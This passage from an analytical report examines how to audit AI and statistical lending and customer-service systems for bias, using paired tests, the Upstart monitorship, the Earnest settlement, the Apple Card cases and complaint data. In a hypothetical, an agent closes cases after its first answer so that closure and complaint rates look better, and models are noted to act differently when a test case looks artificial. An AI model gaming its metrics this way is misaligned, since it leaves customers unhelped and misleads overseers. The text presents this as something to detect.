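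Each decision in AgentFairBench was a single request to a model, so the benchmark does not yet test agents at work. In one condition the model could request more information, but it received none and still made a decision. Morla and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in how often the model made these requests. With a real lending agent, such requests could matter a great deal, since an applicant who has to send another document may give up. No published experiment appears to have run matched loan applications through an agent with working tools.

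Researchers have studied advice more, especially advice about where to live. Samad and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York to buyers who were Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. They measured whether each model suggested an area more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race. Some models steered buyers on race alone, and more did so when the prompt added preferences such as safety or a family home. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black families mainly to majority-Black areas on the South Side, which often had fewer economic opportunities, and sent other families with the same preferences mainly to the North Side.

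The pattern did not hold in Houston, where adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers towards Black areas. A bank with a mortgage adviser in several cities would therefore need to test it in each one, using realistic requests. Samad and colleagues stated race outright, but a real adviser would more often infer it from a name or earlier conversations. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Haim and colleagues in which names associated with Black women led to the least advantageous advice across 42 prompts.

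Financial agents don't seem to have been tested for how they handle refunds or respond to dialect, but the same method would be easy to apply. An auditor could write two messages about the same disputed payment, one in standard English and one in African American English, and ask speakers of both to confirm that the messages mean the same thing. She would then compare the refund, the evidence requested, the number of replies and whether the customer reached an employee. If she checked only whether the agent eventually paid, she would miss cases where a customer had to ask repeatedly.

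### What paired tests miss

The main limitation of paired tests is that they detect bias only in response to details the auditor thinks to change. If an auditor changed only the name of the courier in the opening example, the first agent would misread her income in both versions, and the third would refuse both. The test would show no gap, even if the error mostly affected one ethnic group. To detect the error, the auditor would have to compare an applicant paid by four companies with one who earned the same total from a single employer. The auditor would then need data on real applicants to find out which groups the error affects most.

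The average gap across test pairs can also differ from the effect on real applicants. Suppose a minority name lowers the approval rate by 10 percentage points for borderline applications and has no effect on others. If 30% of the test cases are borderline, the test will find a gap of 3 points. If half of the minority's real applications are borderline, the true effect is 5 points. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the test cases to match the bank's applicants, but the result will still leave out people who never applied.

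A good result may also be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann found no bias in Gemma's decisions, but the model still represented race internally, and artificially strengthening that signal could reverse its decisions. They also found that changing the prompt could bring out bias, even when the new prompt didn't ask for it. A bank should therefore repeat the test whenever it rewrites the agent's instructions, even for reasons unrelated to fairness.

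Finally, an agent may behave differently when a case looks artificial. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one, and its refusals often cited the mention of race in the prompt. A live system given only names would probably not have refused for that reason. Round incomes, missing documents and a name that doesn't match the email address could also make a test application look artificial. The auditor can check for this by running unaltered copies of recent applications through the test system. If the test system approves them at a noticeably different rate from the live agent, she can't rely on the paired results until she has found out why.

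## Evidence from lenders in operation

Records from lenders in operation show the refusals, prices and delays that real applicants faced, while paired tests show only how a system responds to altered applications. Most of the evidence from lenders concerns statistical models, so it can't show how often AI agents discriminate. It does show which checks have found problems at lenders and which problems went unnoticed for years.

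### Mortgage prices at online and traditional lenders

Researchers know most about American mortgages, because lenders must record the race of applicants. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Lenders pass many mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bear the loss if the borrower defaults. The companies base their fee for this mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk can't explain why a lender charges one of them more.

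Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year. Moving the application online did not reliably remove the gap. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps at online lenders were similar to those at other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, online lenders had smaller gaps in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019.

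Researchers from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute reached a contrasting result, finding little or no gap in the terms that online lenders offered Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021). They adjusted for loan size as well as the factors that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use, which may partly explain the difference. Arranging a mortgage has fixed costs, so a lender can reasonably charge a higher rate on a small loan. But if minority borrowers take smaller loans on average, the adjustment would also hide any overcharging of borrowers with small loans.

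The word "proven" in the headline is too strong. Borrowers choose their lenders, and people who compare rates online might get a better price from any lender. Interest rates are also only part of the cost, since borrowers can often pay a larger upfront fee for a lower rate.

When a lender replaces a simple model with machine learning, some groups of borrowers may gain more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on American mortgages to predict default with both kinds of model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

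Machine learning could have this effect by inferring an applicant's race from other variables or by finding more complicated patterns in legitimate ones. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the second, so a lender that searched only for proxies would miss most of the effect. However, they applied their models to past loans, so they predicted the effect rather than observing it in lenders' actual decisions.

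These comparisons also cover only people who obtained mortgages, so they leave out people who were refused and people who didn't apply because they expected to be.

### Upstart's independent monitor

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning models approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. The models use data on applicants' education and credit history. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's team included BLDS, one of the companies now suing over the 2026 change to Regulation B.

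Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the tests. For approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio and investigated further if it was below 0.90, which is stricter than the usual four-fifths. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation across all applicants, and investigated if the result exceeded 0.30. The gap also had to be larger than chance would likely produce.

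Differences below the second threshold can still be expensive. If interest rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a gap of up to 1.8 points would pass. On a $12,000 loan over three years, paying 15.5% rather than 14% costs a borrower about $320. The monitor found higher rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of the gaps reached the threshold.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than white applicants. A year later, their approval rate was lower than that of white applicants, though the ratio was still above 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants remained below 0.90. The public version of the 2022 report leaves out many results as commercially sensitive, which limits what outsiders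 can check.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, deliberately did not control for creditworthiness when it measured these gaps, because it reasoned that even a legitimate measure of risk might have a fairer substitute. It therefore treated a ratio below 0.90 as a reason to look for a better model, not as proof of a violation. In the firm's experience, credit models often show a gap of this size for at least one group.

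The monitor also checked whether any input acted as a close proxy, which it defined as a variable that predicts risk solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. It found no evidence of this for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that was not the main reason they predicted risk. Many credit variables measure lengths of time, so lenders often cap them, for example by treating every account open for more than ten years as ten years old.

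The proxy test examined one input at a time, so it could not detect inputs that were harmless separately but became a proxy when the model combined them. This limitation is greater for an agent, which has no fixed list of inputs.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

After finding the gap in approvals, the monitor trained many versions of Upstart's core model, with different settings and combinations of variables. It compared each version's approval ratios and prediction errors with those of the model in use. A version was not acceptable if it introduced a significant gap for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. Most versions failed because they were much less accurate or did not improve the ratios.

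Relman Colfax focused on two of the alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4. The points in the table are units of Upstart's confidential measure of error in predicting both default and early repayment.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
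| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor favoured Model 2, but it and Upstart disagreed about whether the model's loss of accuracy was acceptable. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary between sets of borrowers. It calculated about a 68% chance that the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure, and considered any alternative model with an average error in that range accurate enough. Upstart preferred to test two models on the same borrowers and compare the results directly.

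The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the existing model's errors on five samples of borrowers are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The averages are 500 and 505. The existing model's average is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But the alternative did worse on every sample by the same amount, so Upstart could reject it with confidence.

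Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, for the same reason that paired tests are more sensitive than comparisons of unrelated applicants, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, warns that if an alternative must match the existing model's performance exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one. Developers have already tuned the existing model to maximize performance on the chosen measure, so nearly any fairer version will do slightly worse.

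The monitor's standard has a different weakness, because its range narrows as the lender tests on more samples. Using 15 samples instead of five would have reduced the range from 10 points to about 5, which the monitor thought too narrow. A lender with more data could therefore reject more alternatives even if adopting them would cost it no more. It would be better to set the acceptable loss in advance, in business terms. Some lenders already do something similar. If they would keep using a model whose performance had fallen by 5% since development, they also accept a fairer alternative that performs up to 5% worse.

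The monitor tested whether a small loss of accuracy would matter in practice. It trained two simplified models, one less discriminatory than the other, on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better in two of five subsets. This suggests that part of the other model's advantage was limited to the period it was trained on. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the fairer model reflected information from the test period, and the monitor couldn't tell whether this affected the result.

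Model 2 also performed almost identically to Upstart's model when predicting only default. Its disadvantage was therefore presumably mostly in predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but is irrelevant to whether the applicant can afford the loan.

The estimates of lost profit probably make the alternatives look worse than they were. The estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, so any model with different predictions appears to be wrong. On borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The estimates also leave out refused applicants who would have repaid.

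Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could no longer recommend Model 2. It instead recommended that Upstart repeat the search at each update. This is a practical response to audits going out of date, because Upstart can still use the procedure after the model changes.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the dispute over accuracy was unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart maintained that the monitor's approach would unacceptably harm its models' accuracy. It had also developed its own search technique, which the monitor did not validate, using a second model to find disparities in the first and feed back corrections. Upstart planned to use this technique to reduce disparities in approvals only when a ratio fell below 0.80. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models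 after report finds race approval disparities*, the company described the gap for Black applicants as an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Upstart's model was the fairest available.

The legal reason for such searches came from disparate impact, so the 2026 amendment to Regulation B has weakened that reason for ordinary consumer loans. A bank can still use the method on an AI agent. It could run stored applications through versions with different instructions, tools or underlying models, then compare approval ratios and errors. It would need to run each version several times to account for random variation.

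### Earnest's untested models

In July 2025, Earnest, an American company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office sets out the settlement terms and the allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

The first concerned the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their student loans. Earnest's refinancing model used it to score applicants until September 2017. A graduate who had never missed a payment could receive a worse score because others from her college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Scoring people by zip code has the same problem.

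Massachusetts requires Earnest to keep the cohort default rate and school rank out of its models, whereas Upstart changed how it used education data. Before the monitorship, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores and started using graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for those colleges, Upstart treated the college as if its graduates earned 10% more than the average for all colleges. An auditor can check Earnest's ban more easily, but Upstart's adjustment keeps some information that may help strong applicants from colleges with low average earnings.

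The second allegation concerned a rule that Earnest used until June 2023 to reject anyone without at least a green card, the document that shows permanent US residence. Earnest applied the rule before people had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. An auditor who compared approval rates among completed applications would have missed the people it rejected. A decision log should therefore start with the first automated check and include any question that can end an application early.

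The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, examine the effects of certain inputs, or review its human underwriters' individual decisions for discrimination. Until 2018, those underwriters could override the model, and applicants with similar finances sometimes received different outcomes. Employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest later designed a model partly to replicate its earlier decisions. A bank could repeat this mistake by giving an agent past decisions as examples to follow.

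Earnest had a written policy requiring a certificate for each new lending criterion to confirm that it complied with the company's fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one. An auditor should therefore ask to see the certificates and test results as well as the policy. The recorded reasons for refusals were also unreliable, because employees chose them from a menu that lacked some of the true reasons, and they sometimes selected a reason other than the true one.

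Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models at least once a year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a list of models with the dates each was in use. For every applicant, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, any price offered and the repayment history of any loan. With these records, an auditor could calculate most of the bias measures that lenders use. For an agent, though, a yearly test would be too infrequent, and a test triggered by updates would miss unannounced updates.

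### Apple Card and the accusation of sex bias

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the part customers see, and Goldman decided who got a card and on what terms. In November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's founders reported a similar difference. The posts led New York's financial regulator to investigate.

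*Report on Apple Card Investigation* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The department used regression to analyse data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department about discrimination. The bank cited factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, and its decisions appeared consistent with its policy.

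Many of the couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms. But spouses often have different credit histories, for instance because only one is named on the mortgage. A lender that judges applicants individually can therefore give spouses very different credit limits without considering sex.

The finding is good evidence that Goldman did not hold women to a stricter standard than men with the same credit records, but weaker evidence about whether a fairer way of setting credit limits existed. If wives are less often named on mortgages, an analysis that controls for credit history will not show the resulting gap in limits. The Upstart monitor would have measured the gap before making that adjustment and, if it was large enough, looked for alternatives. Two competent examiners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same lender because they started with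 different comparisons.

The complaints revealed poor service. Federal law required Goldman to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, and the entrepreneur reported that a customer-service employee could not explain why the couple's limits differed. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing. Within days of the posts, Goldman reviewed both couples' files, raised the women's limits to match their husbands' and ended the six-month wait. The new limits are weak evidence of earlier bias, since the bank was under public pressure. But the quick response showed that Goldman could have offered faster reviews from the start.

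### Apple Card disputes that went unanswered

While New York was examining Goldman's credit decisions, the bank was mishandling disputes about card payments. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) covers failures from August 2019 until at least December 2021. Goldman agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

When a customer reports a billing error in writing, an American card issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days, then investigate and send a decision within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days. Goldman sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 decisions late or not at all. Some customers didn't know whether they had to pay a disputed amount to avoid interest. In hundreds of cases, Goldman told credit-reporting agencies that customers had failed to pay before it had resolved their disputes, which could hurt their chances of getting credit elsewhere.

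Customers reported disputes through Apple's Wallet app, and Apple was supposed to forward them to Goldman. From June 2020 it failed to forward tens of thousands of them, according to CFPB findings quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million Over Apple Card*.

Simple checks could have found these failures, which no analysis of approvals would have revealed. Goldman could have listed every dispute that had gone 30 days without an acknowledgement or 90 days without a decision. Disputes that Apple did not forward would have been missing from Goldman's records, so the two companies would have had to compare the number of reports customers submitted with the number Goldman received. Banks that divide a task among several AI agents need the same check at every handover, because a case that one agent drops will be missing from the next agent's log.

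Four days before the launch, a presentation to Goldman's board described the disputes system as "not fully ready" but reported no significant obstacles to launching. Apple could seek $25 million from Goldman for every 90 days that the bank delayed the launch. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024) required the bank to pay $19.8 million in compensation and a $45 million penalty. Apple paid a $25 million penalty.

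The CFPB also found that the companies had misled customers about interest-free instalments for Apple devices. Their advertising and checkout process led people to expect automatic enrolment, which didn't always happen. A customer might learn of this only from a later statement, so low complaint numbers soon after a purchase would have been weak evidence that enrolment was working.

The CFPB ended its consent order against Apple in September 2025 and waived any alleged failure to comply with it (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025). Apple had already paid the penalty, but the bureau could no longer use the order to monitor how Apple handled disputes.

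### Which lenders come under examination

The four cases can't show how common these problems are, because they are not a random sample of lenders. An advocacy group's research led to the Upstart monitorship, and Upstart then agreed to share its data. The Apple Card inquiry followed posts by prominent men in the technology industry. Most of the people who complained to New York's regulator already had good access to credit and received less than they expected. Applicants who are used to refusals may be less likely to complain, even if they have better grounds.

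Supervisors also find problems that never become well-known cases. In one year of examining other institutions, the New York State Department of Financial Services found lenders that gave staff too much discretion over loan applications and lenders with inadequate safeguards for outside companies involved in lending. Firms that no one has examined may have the same faults, so a firm with a published finding against it may be no worse than its competitors.

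None of the four cases concerns an AI agent, since the lenders' products all date from before agents built on language models were in use. Public findings can also take years. Massachusetts settled with Earnest nearly eight years after the company stopped using the cohort default rate, and the CFPB issued its orders on the Apple Card more than five years after the first failures. At that pace, harm from an agent that a bank introduced in late 2026 might not lead to a public finding until the early 2030s. Until then, a bank's clean enforcement record would be weak evidence that its agents treat customers fairly.

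## Complaints, surveys and conversations as signs of dissatisfaction

Abandoned chats, complaints and the wording of customers' messages can show a bank that its AI agent has a problem long before any public finding, which can take years. A customer who gives up on the agent leaves a record within minutes. But these signs come only from customers who notice a problem and react to it, so the bank can misjudge how much dissatisfaction there is and which groups feel it.

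### Six signals, from least effort to most

Customers can close a chat window with no effort, but appealing to an ombudsman, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and firms, can take months of correspondence.

| Signal | Rate | Dissatisfied customers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned chat | Conversations the customer leaves before getting an answer ÷ conversations started | Those who stay to the end and get a wrong answer |
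| Repeat contact | Closed cases where the customer returns with the same problem within 14 days ÷ closed cases | Those who give up, return later or use another channel |
| Request for a person | Conversations where the customer asks for an employee ÷ all conversations | Those who don't know they can ask |
| Low rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5 ÷ ratings received | Those who ignore the request for a rating |
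| Complaint | Complaints the firm records ÷ customers served | Those who don't notice the harm or expect no remedy |
| Appeal to an ombudsman | Complaints taken to the ombudsman ÷ complaints the firm rejected or left unanswered | Those who accept the firm's answer or run out of time |

The signals that take customers the least effort to give are also the most ambiguous. A customer may close a chat because the agent's first message answered her question or because she lost patience. The bank can often tell which by checking what she did next. A phone call within the hour, for example, suggests she lost patience. Requests for a person are also ambiguous, because some customers ask for an employee before they describe the problem, while others ask only after the agent has failed. A bank should record when in the conversation the customer made the request and whether she then reached anyone.

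Ratings depend heavily on who responds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers, or 10%, are dissatisfied. If 30% of them leave a low rating and 10% of the others leave a good one, low ratings make up 25% of the total. If instead only 5% of the dissatisfied customers respond, because most have already given up, low ratings make up about 5%.

None of the six rates includes customers who never get through. MoneyAge's *Millions in UK lacking confidence in financial services sector, FCA study finds* reports that an estimated 7.4 million people in Britain tried and failed to contact at least one financial provider in the year to May 2022. The most vulnerable people were the most likely to struggle. Those failures predate AI agents. An agent that replies at once could prevent many such failures, but it could also hide them, because a customer who gets an irrelevant reply will count as served.

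### How closing cases early improves the figures

An agent can improve most of these rates without solving any more problems. Suppose 1,000 customers dispute a card payment and the agent solves 700 of the disputes. One version of the agent keeps each case open until the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Another closes each case after sending its first answer, so when 120 of the 300 customers with unsolved problems come back, the system gives each a new case number. With either version, 20 customers complain.

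| Measure | Case stays open until the customer confirms | Agent closes the case after its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 700 | 700 |
| Cases recorded | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Share of cases closed | 70% | 100% |
| Complaints per 100 cases | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The second version appears better on both rates. Its abandonment rate is also close to zero, because the agent ends the conversation before the customer can leave. If the bank identifies repeat contacts by case number, it will find none. Ratings may improve if the agent asks for them when it closes the case, before the customer discovers that the refund hasn't arrived. A supplier that charged for each closed case would earn more from the second version.

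The bank can fix this by counting problems rather than cases. If it matches contacts by customer and transaction, it will find the 120 people who came back. It can check its own accounts to see whether it paid each promised refund. For problems that leave no record, it can phone a random sample of customers whose cases the agent closed. With 200 answers, it could estimate the share of unsolved problems at 30%, give or take about 6 points, which is precise enough to show that a 100% closure rate overstates how many problems were solved.

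Complaint rates can also understate dissatisfaction if the agent decides what to log as a complaint. "This is the third time I've asked" expresses dissatisfaction, but an agent could easily log it as a query. An employee should read a sample of the messages that the agent did not log as complaints. Cases can also get lost when passed between companies, as the Apple Card disputes did.

### Why the group with more harm may complain less

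Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers in each of two groups, and its agent harms more of them in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share harmed | 2% | 4% |
| Customers harmed | 200 | 400 |
| Share of harmed customers who complain | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Complaints | 40 | 20 |

Group B suffers twice the harm but makes half the complaints. A manager who looked only at complaints would send investigators to group A.

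If the bank knew how likely harmed customers in each group were to complain, it could correct the figures by counting each complaint from A as 5 harmed customers and each from B as 20. The result depends heavily on those weights. If 1 in 10 harmed customers in B complained, rather than 1 in 20, the same 20 complaints would imply 200 harmed customers, and the two groups would be equal. The bank can't work out the right weights from complaints alone.

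It could instead contact customers at random and ask about problems they had not reported. It would need about 1,140 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 4%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for approval rates. Asking everyone the same factual questions, such as whether an expected refund arrived, would also reveal some harm that customers had not recognised.

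A rise in complaints can also be a good sign. If the bank made complaining easier and a fifth of group B's harmed customers then complained, complaints from B would rise from 20 to 80 with no increase in harm. A target for reducing complaints would discourage the bank from doing so.

### Who complains in the United States

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, measured how much complaint rates can differ among people who have suffered the same wrong. Customer records identified the victims in nine consumer protection cases. Raval matched these records by zip code with complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports to government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus.

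Few victims complained. The five cases with average losses of roughly $30 to $110 drew between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims, while the four with average losses of about $500 or more drew between 28 and 144. If an agent wrongly charged 1,000 customers $40 each, the authorities might therefore receive fewer than eight complaints. More customers would presumably complain to the bank.

Areas with more Black or Hispanic residents also had fewer complaints per victim. After Raval controlled for other area characteristics, such as income and education, the ratio of complaints to victims fell by 61% as the Black share of residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share. The effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and five for Hispanic residents. Raval compared zip codes rather than individuals, so the results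 don't establish that Black victims complain less than white victims in the same zip code.

Raval then tested several explanations for the gap. Victims in minority areas not knowing where to complain did not fit, because the gap also appeared among those who had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out. Distrust of government did not fit either, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed the same pattern. Raval considers lower general social trust more likely. If that is right, a more prominent complaint button in an agent's chat window won't be enough, and a bank will have to approach customers itself.

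Using its complaint database, the CFPB found in 2021 that areas where at least 95% of residents were Black had twice the complaint rate of areas where at most 5% were. The lowest-income areas submitted about 30% more complaints per resident than areas with typical incomes. These findings need not contradict Raval's, because the CFPB measured complaints per resident and Raval measured complaints per victim. If harm is common enough in an area, its residents can file more complaints than average even though each victim is less likely to file one. Among all Consumer Sentinel complaints from 2015, heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints than areas with few Black residents, but more than three times the estimated rate of victimisation once Raval weighted the complaints for differences in how likely victims were to complain. That estimate assumes that the pattern in nine cases, mostly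 frauds, holds for every kind of complaint.

Raval (2019) found that the CFPB received much higher rates of complaints from Black and college-educated areas than the Federal Trade Commission or the Better Business Bureaus did. A bank that monitored only one of these channels could reach the wrong conclusion about which customers were unhappy.

Counting only successful complaints can add another distortion. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021) reports that about 5% of complaints to the CFPB resulted in financial restitution. Complaints from the areas with the lowest incomes and the largest Black populations were about 30% less likely to result in restitution than those from high-income areas with few Black residents. The complaints may have differed in merit, so the gap alone does not prove unfair handling. But if the bank in the earlier example upheld half of group A's complaints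 and 35% of group B's, it would record 20 upheld complaints from A and 7 from B, even though B had twice the harm.

The CFPB data do not identify AI as a cause of complaints. The CFPB (2021) refers to 13 products and more than 40 sub-products that people can complain about, and a complaint about a refused refund falls under the same product whether an employee or an AI agent refused it. Some customers mention a chatbot when they describe the problem, but a customer who received only a letter may not know that an AI agent was involved.

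### Complaints to Britain's ombudsman

In Britain, customers who can't settle a complaint with a bank or insurer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. In February 2026, the service told the Mills review that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI" (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). Its chief operating officer made the same point a month later in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026). This is weak evidence that AI causes few problems. If a customer was refused a loan because an agent misread her bank statements, she would probably complain about the refusal and might never mention AI.

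The number of complaints is a poor guide to the quality of service because it depends on the ombudsman's rules. In 2024/25 the Financial Ombudsman Service received 305,726 complaints about financial products. It upheld 37% of those that consumers brought themselves and 27% of those from professional representatives, such as claims management companies. After it then began charging representatives to refer cases, they brought 4,300 in one quarter, compared with about 37,100 in the same quarter a year earlier, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Over the year, the share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18% (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*).

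The decline has since slowed. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 53,600 complaints between April and June 2026, down from 68,000 a year earlier, when many were about commission on car loans. A bank that introduced an agent in 2025 could therefore have seen its ombudsman cases fall sharply even if its service had got worse. It would do better to compare its cases with those of similar firms over the same months, and to separate complaints by product and by who brought them.

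British financial firms report the complaints they receive to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) every six months, but the FCA publishes figures for an individual firm only if it reports at least 500 complaints in six months or 1,000 in a year (FCA's *Firm complaints data 2025 H2*). An outsider therefore can't use these data to monitor a small lender that has handed its customer service to an AI agent.

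Customers' use of AI is also changing complaint figures. From a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the responses it received to its initial assessments. It found that AI could help people organise a complaint or overcome a language barrier, but some submissions were very long or cited laws that didn't exist. If complaints become easier to write, more harmed customers may complain, including some from groups that used to stay silent. Weak complaints may also increase. A bank that compares complaint rates from before and after 2025 could mistake either change for a decline in its service.

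### A survey of 4,073 Americans

Surveys can reach people who never contact their bank. The most detailed recent survey on AI in finance is *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The research centre NORC interviewed 4,073 adults, mostly online, between 12 September and 16 October 2025. It drew them from a panel of randomly selected households, so the sample is much more representative than one made up of people who choose to rate a chat.

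Interviewers told respondents that financial companies were already using AI. They later asked whether respondents had, as far as they knew, personally encountered AI in any of a list of situations. The most common answer was customer service chatbots, at 46%. Interviewers then asked those respondents, "how did you feel about your experience with the financial company?"

| Encounter with AI | Generally positive | Generally negative | No opinion |
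|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud alert | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Automated credit decision | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Customer service chatbot | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Personalised loan offer | 33% | 32% | 35% |

More people felt negative than positive about chatbots, but the 6-point difference is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce with about 1,870 people answering that part of the question. Consumer Reports concludes in its closing summary that most people who are aware of encountering AI report negative experiences, but its own figures don't support this. Even for chatbots, negative answers reach a majority (54%) only if people with no opinion are left out.

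The answers also depend on more than the quality of an AI agent. A respondent could feel negative because the bank refused a refund she had no right to, or positive because a chatbot was friendly while giving her wrong information. The result for credit decisions could largely reflect how many respondents got the loan. Many of the chatbots were probably scripted, and people who had dealt with AI without realising it did not answer the question. Only 1% of respondents said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of their examples were routine automation, such as overdraft protection.

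Some survey questions measure attitudes to AI rather than experiences of it. *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, a Consumer Reports policy paper based on the same survey, lists among its main findings that 42% of Americans view the growing use of AI in financial services negatively. That figure matches the one for chatbots, but it covers all respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot. Of those who considered the situation relevant to them, 65% would be uncomfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem. This result can help a bank decide whether to offer a human alternative, but it doesn't measure how well existing agents fix billing problems.

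When asked how often firms should check that their AI systems work fairly and correctly, 58% of respondents said continuously and only 4% said when problems or complaints arise.

A bank that wants to measure dissatisfaction with its agent could borrow from Britain's Financial Lives survey, in which the FCA asks whether people tried to contact a provider or complain, as well as whether they succeeded. The bank could ask a random sample of customers whether they had a problem, whether they tried to report it, what happened and whether it is now solved. It should also follow up people who don't reply, because the results will look too good if customers with little confidence in the financial industry ignore the questionnaire. In the 2024 Financial Lives survey, 18% of British adults with low financial capability had confidence in the industry, compared with 39% of all adults.

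### Klarna's partial return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers instalment payments and banking, was an early and prominent user of AI in customer service. In 2024 it announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and matched their customer satisfaction scores. It also reported that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that the time to resolve a request fell from 11 minutes to less than two.

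In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, gives details that suggest a smaller change than the reversal described in headlines. The new scheme for freelance support staff had two people in it at that point, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

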